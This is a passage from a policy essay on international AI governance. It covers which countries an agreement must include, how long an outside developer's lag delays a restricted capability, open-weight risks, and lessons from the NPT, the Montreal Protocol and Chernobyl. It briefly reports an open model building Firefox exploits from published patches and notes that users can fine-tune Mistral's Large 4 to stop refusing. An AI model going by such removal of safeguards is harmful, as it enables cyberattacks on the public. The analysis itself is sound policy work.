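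| Criminals use AI to attack hospitals | A few companies to write repairs, and every country to install them | An old computer is vulnerable wherever it is |
| A company trains a forbidden model in a rented data centre | Every country with large data centres | The company can choose the country with the weakest rules |

Including every country would add little protection against the first two dangers. But for DNA orders and cyberattacks, an agreement between only the US and China would leave most of the world's DNA sellers and computers uncovered.

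### Do rules need consent?

Governments may resist rules they had no part in writing. India called the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 discriminatory because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but forbids its other members from acquiring them. India has never joined, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

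But countries often follow rules that others wrote. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, rich countries dominated the institutions that drew up new banking standards. Wilkinson and colleagues find that poorer countries had little influence over the standards, even though the crisis had hurt their economies too. Many adopted them anyway. AI may follow the same pattern, because a country that depends on American chips or wants to sell software in Europe has a strong reason to accept the conditions that come with them.

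A country's consent matters most when it can refuse. India could refuse because it had nuclear scientists and a reactor. In AI, the countries best able to refuse are those with large data centres, skilled engineers or an important part of the chip supply chain, far fewer than the 118. But willing cooperation also makes rules easier to enforce. Malaysian customs officers would probably look harder for diverted chips if their government had helped write the rule than if it had come from Washington.

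### How much can one outsider undo?

A country outside an agreement can build what its members have given up. Suppose American labs are on course in January 2027 to create a model that can design a dangerous pathogen, and they agree not to. If the best developer outside the agreement is six months behind and keeps up its usual pace, it will have such a model in July, and the agreement will have delayed the danger by six months.

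The outsider may slow down once the leaders stop producing anything new for it to copy. If g is its gap in months and s is its speed as a fraction of the leaders' old pace, then:

delay = g / s

A six-month gap gives a delay of six months at full speed (s = 1) and twelve months at half speed (s = 0.5).

If only the United States restricted a capability, the most advanced developer not bound by the restriction would be Chinese. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Raschka put the latest gap at about three months.

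If China joined the restriction, the best remaining developer would probably be Mistral, in Paris. It launched Large 4 in October 2026 and released the weights at the end of that month. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that Large 4 is the best model from outside the United States and China, but that it scored below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

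Raschka's comparison does not include Mistral's Large 4, so estimating that model's gap takes some guesswork. Maier (2026) reports in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that Large 4 is about level with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on an index of coding ability. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Private tests have put open-weight models in general eight to ten months behind. Six to ten months therefore seems a fair estimate of Mistral's gap.

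China's participation would be essential, but on these figures it would extend the delay by only a few months unless France joined too. France and the rest of the EU would also be much easier for Washington to persuade. The next-best developers, in countries such as South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, are probably further behind, so each of those governments would add some time by joining. Most of the 118 countries would add none, unless they allowed a foreign developer to build a large data centre.

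Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Maier. Together they are about as fast as 9,500 H100s and have roughly an eighth of the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger. At 40% of full speed, they could reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations in about ten months. Inspectors who checked only American and Chinese data centres would miss them. The US government could block further chip sales to Mistral, but that would not disable the chips it already has.

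The delay could also be shorter than Mistral's own gap suggests. Even if new releases stopped, anyone with enough chips could still download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the leaders, and train it further. A developer that did this at half the leaders' old pace would catch up in six months.

Six months is enough time to fix many flaws in widely used software, but far too little to solve alignment or replace every old computer in the world's hospitals.

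### Do those who bear the risk deserve a say?

If an American or Chinese company lost control of a very powerful model, people in Ghana or Peru might suffer as much as people in California. The UN made this point when it published its AI advisory body's findings. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* quotes a press release warning that AI's effects could fall on most people "without their having any say".

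The moral argument for including more countries is strong, and it would hold even if inclusion made AI no safer. But it does not show that more participants would choose stricter rules. The New Delhi declaration covered the dangers of AI in much less depth than the Bletchley declaration, though many more countries supported it. Before the Geneva dialogue, governments ranked help with computers and skills above safety.

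Including a country's government does not necessarily give its people a say. An authoritarian government, for example, might use its influence to protect its own surveillance systems. Hearings for scientists, patients and workers could include people whose governments represent them poorly, but would not give them a vote.

### Can a wider group restrain both rivals?

The nuclear precedent is discouraging for countries that hope to restrain the United States and China. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised in return to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. The countries without nuclear weapons have had no way to enforce the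 promise.

Countries that supply something AI developers need could do better if they were willing to risk retaliation. Chatham House advises middle powers to become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain.

Other countries may be more useful for detecting violations of an agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply.

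AI training leaves no such trace in the air, so inspectors would need access to data centres. Beijing might find it easier to admit a team from Brazil, Switzerland and Singapore than one from the US Commerce Department. The same team could visit Colossus 2 in the United States. Supplying inspectors whom both sides might accept seems a better safety reason to include more countries than the hope that 100 small countries could outvote the two large ones, since the UN's vote of 117 to two on its scientific panel did not change American policy.

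### Are open weights a safe way to share AI?

For many countries, inclusion is as much about being able to use AI as about helping to govern it. Open-weight models are the cheapest way to give them access. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. No foreign company or government can switch these models off. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral makes a similar offer to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI.

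Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio disagreed about the safety of open-source AI on their panel in Paris in February 2025. The BBC reports that Fu thought open source was the most effective way to keep AI from causing harm, because it gave people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems". She said the secrecy of the large American companies made people nervous. Bengio replied that openness also left AI available for criminals to misuse.

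Their views were closer than this suggests. Bengio conceded that it was easier to find safety problems in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. In her own account, Fu accepted that open source "carries risks" but said it let developers find and fix weaknesses sooner.

Her argument works better for ordinary software than for AI models. Developers can correct a flaw in an open program and send everyone an update, but they cannot remove a dangerous ability from the copies of an open-weight model that people already have. Outsiders also see less of these models than the word "open" implies. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable releases came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without it, researchers can examine the weights but often cannot tell where a fault came from.

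Evidence from 2026 gives Bengio's worry more weight. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 built its attacks on Firefox using repairs that the browser's developers had already published but not yet sent to users. Openness let the developers share their repairs, but it also let the model work out from them what the flaws were and how to exploit them.

Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in a set of standard tests, and it gives a less restricted version only to vetted partners. But as Maier points out, users of the public version can train it to stop refusing.

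The small models in Mozilla's examples create little of this danger. A model that recognises cassava disease cannot break into a browser. Developers could keep releasing such models freely, but test the largest ones for dangerous abilities before release and hold back any that failed. Countries that relied on the largest open models would then need an alternative, perhaps a closed model they could rent on guaranteed terms. Without that guarantee, many would have good reason to see a safety rule as a way to keep them dependent.

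### Who should agree first?

An opinion article in the South China Morning Post argues that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should sign a treaty first, and predicts that "once China and the US lead, the rest of the world will follow." The treaty's limits would take effect only when models came close to being able to cause a global disaster. A network of AI safety institutes, with China included, would decide whether a model was safe.

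The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, which presented matching drafts in 1967. Other countries then won changes, including the promise on disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy had worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Most of the world followed the two powers into the treaty, with 191 countries joining at some point, although North Korea later announced its withdrawal. France and China, which already had the bomb, joined only in 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

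A few countries outside a treaty might matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a country that builds a nuclear weapon does not usually give it away, whereas a single developer can put a model online for everyone. France joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty 24 years after it opened for signature, but a similar treaty for AI would have to bring in every capable developer fairly soon.

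The Montreal Protocol grew from 24 countries and the European Economic Community, which signed it in September 1987, to every member of the UN by 2009. It grew partly because members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, and partly because developing countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for substitutes. The fund started at $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined, which both did within about two years.

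An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol by giving members reliable access to chips, models and help with testing, and withholding advanced chips from everyone else. This would be harder to do for AI because chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while a company that gives up a dangerous capability may have nothing comparable to sell. The protocol's first members also included the United States, Japan and most of western Europe, which produced most of the world's CFCs. A small group without the United States or China would include almost no frontier AI developers.

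Pax Silica shows the problem with building a group around only one of the two rivals. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* counts 24 signatories, including the EU, which joined in June 2026 after initial French opposition. The group has grown quickly, but its purpose is to reduce dependence on China, so adding members will not turn it into a safety agreement that Beijing could join.

Including every country in talks from the start would be the fairest approach, and would let poor countries shape the terms before the important decisions were final. It would probably also be the slowest. Governments began negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1973. It came into force in 1994, and the United States has never ratified it. Even if an AI agreement took a third as long, it would take seven years, many times longer than any current developer's lead.

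The best order for bringing countries in depends on the danger. Limits on frontier models have to include the United States and China from the start, and it would make sense to add the EU and the main chip suppliers almost immediately. Other countries could help choose the inspectors and the thresholds. Warnings about cyberattacks and checks on DNA orders can begin with any willing countries, because each new member closes a gap and nobody has to wait for a US-China treaty.

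### Will it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that any sequence will produce lasting rules under present conditions. They argue that binding agreement may become possible only after an AI disaster, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore.

The response to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 supports them. Five months after the accident, governments adopted one convention on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and another on helping the countries affected. They moved that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects. The Soviet Union, which had been slow to tell its neighbours about the accident, signed both conventions.

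A disaster does not guarantee cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the response to COVID-19 as disjointed, and find that cooperation is most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers in similar ways and they agree on its cause. An AI accident might meet neither condition. If an American model shut down power stations in China, Beijing might suspect an attack, and the two governments could move further from an agreement. Some accidents could also be too severe to learn from.

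The incidents of 2026 were much smaller than Chernobyl, and so was the response, an AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing alone.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to start drafting treaties now, in separate parts that countries could adopt quickly, and to agree on which AI risks are unacceptable. AI safety institutes would receive the money and legal authority to respond to an emergency, and engineers would develop ways to shut down a dangerous model. Small countries have the most to gain from joining this work early. After the financial crisis, governments that had been outside the negotiations found that others had already written the rules, and there may be even less time to object after an AI disaster.
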